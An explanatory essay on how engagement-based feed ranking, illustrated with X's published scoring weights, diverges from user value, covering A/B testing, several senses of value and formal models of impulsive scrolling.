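# Engagement and user value in recommender systems: how they diverge and how value can be measured

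## How a feed is ranked and what engagement measures

A recommender system is software that selects and orders a few items for a particular person from a collection too large to look through. Online shops use recommender systems for products, and streaming services use them for films. On social media and video platforms, the result is a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos that the platform assembles afresh when the user opens the app. The simplest kind is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without any prediction. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed instead. They estimate what each user will do with each post and put the most promising posts at the top.

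Engagement is what a user observably does with an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, watching, or lingering. Platforms record it automatically and in enormous quantities. They have no comparable record of user value, the worth of an item to the person who sees it, so engagement serves as a proxy, or measurable substitute. The dispute over engagement-based ranking concerns how far engagement and value diverge, and what a platform could measure and rank on instead. Knowing how a feed is ranked helps in following this dispute, because the company that runs the feed makes choices at several points that are easy to miss from outside.

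### From candidate posts to a score

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its ranked feed, "For You", which has a fairly typical design. According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), the system starts with the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. Two services then gather candidate posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches for posts from everyone else. Phoenix uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to measure how well the user and post match. This method is crude but fast enough to cut millions of posts down to a small sample.

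Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words. The remaining posts go to a slower, more thorough model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. For each post, the transformer estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions listed by X, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, dwelling on the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. Models of this kind learn from the platform's logs of which posts it showed and what people did with them. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit that record.

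Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. To get one, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of behaviour × predicted probability of behaviour)

A post's ranking score is a weighted sum over all the predicted behaviours. Unwelcome behaviours, such as reporting the post, have negative weights. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first.

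The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose the model predicts that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01, while for post B both probabilities are 0.03. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33, so B ranks first. If both weights are 1, A ranks first, with 0.11 to B's 0.06. The posts tie when a reply has 3.5 times the weight of a like. Only the weights change in this example, so a more accurate model would not help the engineers choose between the two orders. Somebody at the company has to judge what matters and set the weights accordingly. Facebook changed its weights in this way in 2018, to favour comments and exchanges between friends.

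### What the weights at X look like

When X released its new code in January 2026, its documentation gave the formula above without values for the weights. The company added them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed fifteen of them for the Russian trade press. The figure for viewing time in the table below comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog analysis of the same code. By the blog's count, the August code weights about sixty predictions, many more than the earlier documentation named, so the table shows only a selection.

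| Predicted behaviour | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

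A reply thus counted ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the example, so post B would have ranked higher.

As Antipov relates, the weight for a report multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. Some readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. A one in ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a one in ten thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.023. The weight on a rare behaviour therefore has to be large enough for that behaviour to affect the score at all, but it also reflects how much X wants or dislikes the behaviour, and we can't separate these two effects from the weight alone.

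The weights also change. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to a documentation file discussed at the time by CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026, a reply was worth five reposts. An analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that platforms adjust such weights often, and that Twitter had already changed the 2023 file once since publishing it. The changes seem to have become more frequent. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reported that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026, through three intermediate values, to −55.72 in a release after 24 November, and that the weight for a like is now 0.708. This is one user's reading of the code, again with AI help, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

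After computing the sum, X adjusts it with several multipliers its engineers chose, although it says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics from the system. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. Post B, at 0.33, would still rank above A if it came from an account the user does not follow (0.25 against 0.20). If it were also that account's second post in the feed, its score would drop to about 0.15 and it would rank below A. Another step spreads similar posts apart. Fifty posts remain after these steps, and about 35 are shown, because X runs visibility checks for things like spam after the ranking and keeps some posts in reserve.

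### Deliberate and passive signals

Some of the behaviours in the table are deliberate signals and others are passive. A person who taps "like", or chooses "not interested" or "see less often" from a menu, is choosing to tell the platform something. Watch time and the time a post spends on the screen accumulate whether or not the user wishes to express anything. Passive signals are far more plentiful, since every post on the screen produces some viewing time and only a few produce a tap.

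Viewing time is so abundant that it can heavily influence a feed's ranking despite its small weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that, at 0.004 per second, 125 seconds of viewing add as much to a post's score as a like that is certain to happen. But likes are seldom close to certain. If a post has a 3% chance of a like, the like contributes 0.015 to the score, and four seconds of predicted viewing contribute 0.016. The blog warns that the model may rescale its predictions internally, so the true balance could differ.

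A deliberate act is not always a clear one either. Elon Musk, X's owner, explained in September 2024 that the system treats forwarding a post to friends as one of the strongest signs of liking it, because forwarding takes effort. According to Outlook India's *'We're Currently Not Smart Enough'*, he added that if someone forwarded the post out of outrage, X could not tell. Two years later, sharing by copied link had the largest positive weight in the table. (Platforms can also rank on non-engagement signals, such as answers to surveys, which come with difficulties of their own.)

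Each of these signals concerns a single item, whereas retention measures whether and how often users come back to the platform. A user who returns on Thursday has seen hundreds of posts since Monday, and it is hard to tell which of them, if any, brought the user back. A platform can credit a post for a like within seconds, but retention takes days or weeks to observe and depends on the user's whole experience. Companies have therefore tended to track retention through experiments on the whole system.

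### How A/B tests decide what ships

An A/B test gives different versions of a system to random groups of users. Suppose an engineer at a video platform wants to raise the weight on replies. The platform randomly assigns a million users to the new weights and another million to the old ones, then compares the groups after a couple of weeks. Because the assignment was random, any difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the new weights.

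With groups this large, very small effects can be detected. If people spend an average of 20 minutes a day on the platform, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the averages of two groups of a million is about two and a half seconds. A gain of six seconds a day, or half of one percent, would be distinguishable from noise, though no user would notice it. But a company that ships dozens of such changes a year, each of which passed its test, can end up with a markedly different product.

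Before testing a change to the ranking, a company has to pick the metric that counts as success, usually something like time spent, the number of sessions or the share of users active each day, together with a few others that must not get worse. This choice often determines the weights as well, because engineers can try many combinations and keep whichever raises the chosen metric most. The weight on a reply may then have little to do with what anyone thinks a reply is worth.

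X's code shows signs of such experiments. Antipov notes that some settings of the boost for small authors depend on which experimental group a user is in. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a mechanism that assigns every pair of post and viewer to one of a hundred fixed buckets, so that engineers can withhold a set percentage of pairs and see what changes. The percentage was set to zero.

A two-week test misses effects that take a year to build up, such as users gradually tiring of the product. The test groups also share one platform, so if the new weights lead people in one group to write more replies, some of those replies go to people in the other group, and the measured difference shrinks.

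### From star ratings to viewing time

Early recommender systems asked people for ratings rather than relying on passive signals. GroupLens, a 1994 research system, had readers of internet newsgroups score articles from one to five and predicted a reader's score for a new article from the scores of readers with similar tastes. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of star ratings by ten percent, and it paid the prize in 2009. A rating is at least the user's attempt to say how good something was, but few people bother to rate, and those who do are not typical. On YouTube, nearly all the ratings were five stars, and in 2010 the company replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down.

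Clicks had neither shortcoming, because everyone who used a site produced them without being asked. But they recorded only what a person expected of an item before seeing it, so a video with a misleading title or thumbnail got as much credit as a good one. In 2012 YouTube shifted its recommendations from clicks and views towards watch time, reasoning that people would abandon a video that had tricked them. Facebook made a similar change for news. It first counted the time people spent on a story in the feed, which, as Eadicicco (2016) pointed out, left out time spent with an article outside Facebook. In 2016 it began including that time too.

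X went further in this direction in October 2026, when Musk announced two new models, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. One is a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend viewing a post, and the other is a retrieval model trained to find posts people read all the way through. The ranking model refines a prediction the formula already used, since dwelling on a post was among the fifteen predicted behaviours in January. The retrieval model may matter more, because retrieval determines which posts from strangers can be ranked at all. Reading to the end is also a different target from reading for a long time, so a two-line joke that everybody finishes could do better in retrieval than a careful thread that half its readers abandon.

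IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X did not disclose how much influence the new models have relative to likes and other existing signals, or whether all users already had them. Musk also posted a chart of "user active seconds" and claimed exponential growth, but nobody outside X has verified the figures, and he gave no evidence that separates the effect of the new models from everything else that changed. X also withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules so that spammers cannot study them, Kumari reported in August in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outside researchers have trained and run the scoring model, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), but the release comes with synthetic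 data for experiments, and the probabilities for actual users depend on logs that only X holds.

The chart indicates that Musk measures success by time spent. IBTimes UK observes that a useful explanation may hold a reader's attention, but so may a provocative claim or a heated argument. At the August weight, thirty seconds spent on any of these adds the same 0.12 to the score.

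## What value to a user could mean

Most people would say that a useful explanation is worth more to a reader than a provocation that holds her attention for just as long. They could mean that she would choose the explanation over other posts, that she had asked for posts like it, that she was glad on reflection to have read it, that it left her in a better mood, or that it was good for her to know.

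Research on recommender systems often fails to distinguish these meanings. In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe the usual assumption that a system makes users better off by estimating their preferences and recommending items that satisfy them. They argue that the field has no coherent theory of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted. A platform that wants to rank posts by value has to choose one meaning, because each puts the same posts in a different order.

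### Five senses of value

Economists usually start from revealed preference, the preference we infer from what a person does. An item is then valuable to someone to the extent that they choose it over the alternatives. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford gives the example of his own taste in music, where his revealed preference is the record of what he plays and his stated preference is what he tells people he likes.

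Engagement is not quite the same as revealed preference. If someone puts their phone down with a post on the screen, the viewing time goes up although they have chosen nothing. If they click on a misleading headline, they reveal a preference for the article they expected. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as engagement only if people think it correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On this definition, a designer could treat engagement as evidence of value in any of the five senses.

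A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and it can concern a single post, a type of post or the whole feed. Preferences about the whole feed are often hard to turn into a ranking. For example, a user may want a feed that is accurate, entertaining and varied, but an engineer still has to decide how to rank an entertaining post of doubtful accuracy. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, researchers know little about how users weigh such values against one another.

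People can also want something and wish that they didn't. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things, and second-order desires, which are about what people want to want. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep working as one, but she does not endorse this desire and would rather be a painter. A more familiar example is smokers, most of whom want to quit (Boston University, *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*). In this sense, which I will call reflective endorsement, an item is valuable if the person, after thinking it over, would approve of having spent time on it.

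Ashton and Franklin (2022) call an attitude of this kind a meta-preference. Someone who enjoys a film and is content to enjoy it has a "righteous pleasure", and someone who enjoys it but wishes they didn't has a "guilty pleasure". Dislikes divide in the same way, so a person can also hate something guiltily. Reflective endorsement differs from stated preference because people often answer questions without much reflection. Reflective endorsement also may not exist until someone asks about it. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when prompted, and imagines the lawyer discovering her discontent after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the job.

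Value could instead mean how people feel during and after use. Stray and colleagues note that measures of subjective well-being cover both emotions and judgements about life as a whole, such as whether a person agrees that their living conditions are excellent. These can diverge, so one person can be happier than another in one sense but not in another. Brown contrasts Rosa, who is often in a bad mood but finds deep purpose in her work with autistic children, with Jamal, a cheerful banker who occasionally doubts the point of his work.

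Finally, some things may be good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. The usual examples are health, knowledge, sleep and friendship. Policymakers already combine such objective goods with subjective ones. *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that the OECD's Better Life Index includes both crime rates and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. For a platform to rank items by objective good, someone would have to choose which goods to include.

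### Other people and other uses of time

All five senses concern the person who sees the item. A post can also matter to its author, to people it describes, or to people who have never used the platform. Stray and colleagues give the example of recommendations that send crowds to a formerly obscure place. The visitors may benefit in all five senses while the residents are worse off. If a user cares about the residents, their interests are part of her preferences, but those interests still count if she doesn't.

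An item's value to a user also differs from its effect on her overall welfare, because she could have spent the time on something else. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) account for such alternatives when recommending outings. They define an outing's net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term. One of their rules permits a recommendation only if its net utility is likely enough to be at least zero. Another permits it only if the expected regret, the difference between the best available option and the recommended one, is small. A restaurant across town can satisfy the first rule but fail the second if the diner would have enjoyed a nearby café more.

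Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. The same difficulty arises with feeds, where users mainly give up time. A pleasant clip may still leave someone worse off at midnight if they would otherwise be asleep.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Ana, a nurse, opens her feed and sees four posts. The first is a local paper's report of lead in her neighbourhood's water, and she scrolls on after four seconds because the story frightens her. The second is a stranger's video mocking nurses, which she watches twice before writing a furious reply. The third is a teacher's first lesson in Portuguese, a language Ana has meant to learn for years. She saves it but never opens it. The fourth shows a dog missing a ball, and she laughs and forgets about it.

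| Sense of value | Water report | Video mocking nurses | Saved lesson | Dog clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Low | High | Mixed: saved, never opened | High |
| What she says she wants | High | Low | High | Low, or never mentioned |
| What she endorses on reflection | High | Low | High, unless she drops the plan | Harmless |
| How she feels | Frightened, perhaps relieved later | Angry, then tense | Slightly guilty | Amused |
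| What is good for her | High | Low | High if she does it | Small, and disputed |

If X's model had foreseen Ana's behaviour with certainty, her reply alone would have added 5 to the video's score at the August weights, while her four seconds on the water report would have added 0.016 to the report's score. She behaved much more similarly towards the video and the dog clip, since she chose to watch both. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) report a similar problem that Neil Hunt of Netflix described in 2014. The company's key metric, whether people watched films, could not show whether a viewer was getting value from the service or was addicted to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen also mention feeds full of "hate-reads", things that people read because they dislike them.

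A post that makes someone angry can still be valuable to them. If the video had shown a hospital underpaying its nurses, Ana might have been just as angry but glad to know about it. A system that demoted everything people watch in anger would demote that video as well as the one she saw.

A system that ranked on mood would also have trouble judging the water report, because the report and the mocking video both made Ana feel bad, even though the report could have led her to buy a filter. Asking how she felt a week later might have revealed this difference if she had finished the report. Because she stopped reading early, neither her mood nor her behaviour that evening shows how it could have helped her. A report on a distant disaster would be harder to judge, because knowledge may be good for Ana even when she can't act on it, and people disagree about how much distress that knowledge is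 worth.

Revealed preference gives conflicting evidence about the lesson, because Ana chose both to save it and to leave it unopened. She may dislike grammar exercises and wish she didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty hatred. The value of an item also differs from the value of showing it. If Ana would do the lesson once in every fifty times it appeared, each appearance would be worth, on average, a fiftieth of the value of doing it, minus the irritation of seeing it again. A feed could therefore be right to rank the dog clip higher even if doing the lesson would be worth twenty times as much.

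Stray and colleagues include entertainment among their values and note that it can contribute to well-being, especially in the short term. Few people would mention clips of dogs missing balls if asked to describe their ideal feed, however. Ana is not proud of enjoying the dog clip, but she doesn't regret it either, so it fits neither "righteous" nor "guilty" very well. If reflective endorsement required positive approval, much harmless fun would not count as valuable. It seems more sensible to count an enjoyable item as valuable when the person has no regrets about it.

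### The argument for alternative metrics

The case for replacing engagement, or giving it less weight, depends on four premises:

1. Engagement and value come apart for identifiable kinds of item.
2. Ranking on engagement favours items for which they come apart.
3. Another usable measure tracks value better.
4. Ranking on that measure would leave users better off once everyone has responded to it.

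The invented example of Ana's evening makes premise 1 plausible, but it cannot show how common such items are. The word "identifiable" matters because a platform can write a better formula only if engagement overstates the value of posts in some pattern, rather than at random.

Premise 2 is a further claim. If every post attracted the same amount of attention unrelated to its value, engagement would overstate the value of every post, but the order of the feed would stay the same. The order gets worse only if some posts attract much more of this extra attention than others. Ranking then tends to lift those posts, because it selects for high engagement whatever its source.

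For premise 3, the alternative measure has to be available for enough users and posts to rank a feed, and it has to track value better than engagement does, though it need not be perfect. Value also has to be defined independently of the measure. If a company defines value as a high answer on its survey, the survey tracks value perfectly by definition, and we can't tell whether the survey is any good. Premise 4 covers what happens after a platform switches to the new measure, when creators start making posts that suit it and users may change their habits or leave.

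"Value" also needs to mean the same thing in all four premises. One could easily support premise 1 with posts people regret, premise 3 with a survey about what people want, and premise 4 with an experiment on mood. Each might be sound evidence, but together they wouldn't show that the new measure improves anything in particular.

### Choices cost something

Someone who trusts revealed preference can reply that Ana gives up ten minutes to watch a ten-minute video, whereas she gives up nothing by telling a survey that she wants more documentaries, and that answer may flatter her. Stafford gives the economist's examples of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or who say they want independent bookshops and then buy their books online. Ekstrand and Willemsen acknowledge that, in a former Netflix engineer's experience, implicit signals such as viewing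 "almost always" beat explicit ones such as ratings, and they explain that recommendations based on implicit signals get a better response from users in many applications. But a better response is more of the same behaviour whose value is in question, so it does not settle whether users got more value.

The argument from cost works well for burgers but less well for feeds. Swiping to the next post takes about a second, and if the next video starts by itself, stopping takes more effort than continuing. Ana can lose an hour without ever having chosen an hour of videos over something else. Paying for a subscription is a more considered choice, but it is a choice about the whole service and is little evidence of the value of any one item.

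Choices also depend on what was on offer and what the person knew. Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons why behaviour may not reflect underlying preferences. A person's choices can conflict with each other, too. In an example from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), a party guest keeps finishing the bowl of chips each time the host refills it, and leaves wishing he had eaten fewer. Asking the host to take the bowl away would be a choice as well, as is deleting an app or setting a screen-time limit.

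When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. She may not understand her own desires, in which case a system should follow her behaviour. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and want to change it, and recommendations based on it will reinforce the habit. There are surely other explanations. A user who says she wants documentaries but rarely watches them may want them on Sundays and be too tired for them on weekdays, or she may have given the answer that sounded best. A platform could learn more by showing her a documentary and asking afterwards whether she was glad she watched it.

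Stating a preference can also mean giving something up. If Ana asks for fewer videos that mock nurses and the feed complies, she loses videos she would otherwise have watched. Her request has consequences, and she makes it when she is calmer than she was when she wrote her reply. The argument that choices are better evidence when people must give something up is therefore a strong reason to distrust idle survey answers, but it does not favour engagement over every alternative.

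### Who decides what is good for users

If Ana's choices don't determine what is valuable to her, a company may decide for her. Stray and colleagues illustrate this problem with a person who has an eating disorder and has expressed a wish to see dieting videos. They ask whether a platform that can infer the disorder may, or even must, override that wish if research indicates that such videos harm people with the disorder.

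Defining value as objective good is most open to the charge of paternalism, because it can override everything the user wants. Stated preference and reflective endorsement leave the judgement to the user. Edelman, who proposes collecting richer information about people's values, suggests that people may know what is best for them even if their revealed preferences are not conclusive evidence of it. One can therefore reject clicks as a guide to what is good for people without claiming to know better than they do.

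The company would still choose which question to ask, when to ask it and how much weight to give the answer. *Recommending With, Not For* makes the general point that even recommender system designers who have studied their users' needs still have the final say over the system and how it is evaluated. But a company that ranks on engagement also has to choose the weights. Stray and colleagues argue that no method of combining people's preferences is free of value judgements, since someone has to decide which outcomes and whose preferences count. For example, a feed that ranks on engagement gives what Ana wants while scrolling at midnight priority over what she wants when she wakes up tired.

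A feed may also change what its users want. Ashton and Franklin argue that only a person's meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome or manipulative one, and that knowing what caused the change is not enough. A user who comes to love opera through recommendations, for example, may welcome the change. But this test can fail because a feed might change her meta-preferences too, and she would then approve of a change she would once have resisted.

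Consulting the user more carefully doesn't always remove the conflict. A person with an eating disorder may choose dieting videos, ask for more of them and sincerely endorse the request after reflection. If the platform still withholds the videos, it is acting on a view of what is good for her, and it is hard to see how else it could protect her. Stray and colleagues note that a single diet video may be harmless and that the concern is an endless stream of them. A platform could therefore limit how many it recommends, tell the user that it has done so and leave the videos available through search. This would still be paternalistic, but less so than removing them.

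### What engagement does reveal

Engagement also carries information about value. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* acknowledges that people do click on things that matter to them. Partnership on AI notes that high engagement sometimes means a system has shown someone something important or started a worthwhile debate. A feed that ignored engagement altogether would discard most of what a platform knows about its users.

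This is compatible with the first two premises, because a measure can be informative overall and misleading at the top of the ranking. For example, five of six posts might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on both engagement and value, while the sixth scores 7 on engagement and 2 on value. Engagement and value then have a positive correlation of about 0.4, but a feed that shows only the most engaging post shows the sixth and leaves out the one with a value of 5. Users see only the top of a very long ranking, so errors there matter much more than errors further down.

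The better measure in premise 3 could therefore include engagement. In the example, a platform would do well to keep using engagement for the five ordinary posts if it had other evidence to identify the sixth. How often real feeds put posts like the sixth at the top is an empirical question, and the answer depends on why people keep watching things they value so little.

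## Why people can use a feed more and gain less from it

People may keep watching things they value little because opening an app and staying in it are different decisions. Someone can have a good reason to open a feed for five minutes and still be there forty minutes later. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this difference, in which a platform tries to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only how long they stay. The platform therefore treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users, and the model shows when this works and when it leaves users worse off.

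### Ten items or two

How much users gain from a feed depends heavily on what else they could do with their time. This simplified example doesn't come from the paper. Suppose a session continues after each item with a fixed probability. The expected number of items is then one divided by the probability of stopping, so a session with a 0.5 chance of continuing averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 items, and one with a 0.9 chance averages 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the time an item takes would be worth 1.5 to the user if she spent it on something else.

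On the first feed, the chance of continuing is 0.5 and each item is worth 3 to a user. She sees two items on average and gains 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 3. On the second feed, the chance of continuing is 0.9 and each item is worth 1.6. She sees ten items on average and gains 10 × (1.6 − 1.5) = 1. She sees five times as many items on the second feed but gains a third as much, so a company that compared the feeds by time spent would choose the one she gains less from.

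She would still open the app with feed two, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. If the value of an item fell to 1.4, she would lose an average of 1 per session, and would stay away if she foresaw this. The company can therefore infer from her daily visits that its feed is better than the alternative, but not by how much.

This user has no trouble with self-control. Every item on feed two is slightly better than what she would otherwise be doing, so she never has a reason to leave early. She is still worse off than on feed one, where she would have seen two good items and then left. In the time that ten items take, she would have got 2 × 3 = 6 from feed one and 8 × 1.5 = 12 from the rest of her evening, a total of 18, compared with 16 from feed two.

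### An impulsive self and a deliberating self

Kleinberg and colleagues add a conflict within the user. They divide her into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberating self, which looks ahead. (They call these system 1 and system 2, though they don't rely on the psychological theory behind those names.) Three properties of the feed then matter, along with W, the value of her time elsewhere:

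- The value v is what an item is worth, on average, to the deliberating self while it is still interested.
- The span q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberating self wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- The moreishness p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When one does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

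A session can therefore have two phases. In the first, the deliberating self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. Then the deliberating self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average, this takes another p/(1 − p) items, each of which brings nothing and costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

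expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberating self also decides whether to open the app. It knows the average gain from a session, and if that is negative, it stays away and the session length is zero. This can happen because the items are dull, with v below W, or because the user knows that she won't be able to stop, even if she likes the items a lot.

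Feed one from the example has v = 3, W = 1.5, q = 0.5 and no moreishness. The table shows what happens if the platform makes it more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Stays away | Stays away | 0 | 0 |

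Engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero. At p = 0.7 a session would leave her worse off by 0.5 on average, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero. As long as she still gains something, the platform can lengthen her sessions by making the feed slightly more moreish, and it can keep doing this until she is about to quit.

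Moreish items can be good for users, because they are often better items too. Suppose the items' value rises with their moreishness, so that v = 3 + 3p. The user's gain then rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4.5 at p = 0.5, an improvement she would miss if a designer removed everything moreish. Beyond p = 0.5 her gain falls while sessions keep getting longer, until at about p = 0.84 she sees more than seven items and gains nothing.

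### What session length leaves open

When sessions get longer, a platform can't tell whether span has increased, which is good for the user, or moreishness has, which by itself is bad for her. Measuring session length more precisely would not help, because both changes produce the same data. A two-week A/B test could also miss the harm, because real users, unlike those in the model, probably need more than two weeks to notice that a feed is no longer worth opening.

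Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Feed two in the first example, with its ten items worth 1.6 each, is another such case, and a tool that helped users stop scrolling would not make it any better for them.

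They also give conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If no available item has a moreishness above some small number a, and all values lie within b of a typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2b × (session length on the best feed) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If v₀ = 3, a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and the best feed is like feed one, this comes to about 0.56 out of a possible gain of 3. A site where people look up bus times might meet these conditions, but a video app with millions of clips, some excellent and some merely hard to look away from, almost certainly doesn't.

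To tell which situation it is in, a platform needs other evidence, such as how many people come back. Suppose a second user has better things to do, with W = 2. If moreishness rises from 0.4 to 0.6, she stops coming, while the first user stays longer. A company that looked only at average session length would count this as a success, because the average among those who still visit rises from 2.7 items to 3.5. But the total across both users falls from 5.3 items to 3.5.

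Surveys after a session can also help show whether interest or impulse keeps people on a feed. A very long session is more likely to come from whichever is more persistent, the user's interest or her impulses. If her impulses are more persistent, reported satisfaction must fall with session length once sessions are long enough. If her interest is more persistent, satisfaction must eventually rise. Satisfaction that first rises and then falls would suggest a feed with high value and high moreishness. A platform could also ask people how much time they meant to spend and compare the answer with how long they stayed. But it shouldn't try to minimize the difference, which is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

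Changes to the interface can provide evidence of impulsive viewing. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. A reminder to take a break gives the deliberating self a chance to act, so if many people leave straight after seeing one, they had probably been staying on impulse. In an extension of the model, users choose from a menu of videos instead of watching a single stream, and each additional thumbnail is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. The number of options that maximises engagement then tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it is lower.

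### What the model assumes

Several of these results depend on simplifications. The items are independent draws from the same distribution, so the feed doesn't learn about the user or get worse as she scrolls, and what she watches today doesn't change what she wants tomorrow. Her interest also ends abruptly, but Kleinberg and colleagues find that she behaves in much the same way when enjoyment fades gradually.

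The model also treats the deliberating self's preferences as the user's real ones. This standard is close to reflective endorsement, and someone who thinks people are too strict with themselves when they plan their evenings could reject it. The assumption that extra items are worth nothing is also a convenient simplification, since a person who stays for three more dog clips may have enjoyed all three.

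The most consequential assumption is probably that the user predicts her own behaviour correctly on average. She therefore avoids any feed that would make her worse off, so no feed in the model can harm her for long. Suppose instead that she believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.7. She expects to gain 0.75 from each session, so she keeps opening the app, and she loses 0.5 each time. Mistakes like this one, habits, and what happens to the alternative determine whether people can be worse off with a feed than without it, and not just worse off than with a better feed.

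*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the deliberating self more control. That self accepts or refuses each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides only how much time to spend after accepting. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If a session with the singer lasts ten songs and a calm one lasts four, a platform that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses the singer more than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she misses some music she would have liked, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later sessions. Patient users therefore still benefit more from feeds that can be trained this way. Uğurel and Yabe mention another model, by Anwar and Hardt, in which a recommender exploits the gap between what tempts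 people and what serves them in the long run.

### How much use people would rather avoid

None of this theory measures how much of people's use is impulsive. The best-known estimate comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). *Digital Addiction* defines addiction as habit formation, where using an app today increases the demand for it later, combined with a self-control problem, where people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. The self-control problem is much like the conflict between the two selves.

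In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group was paid $2.50 for every hour they reduced their use over three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They were still using the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as one would expect if use is a habit.

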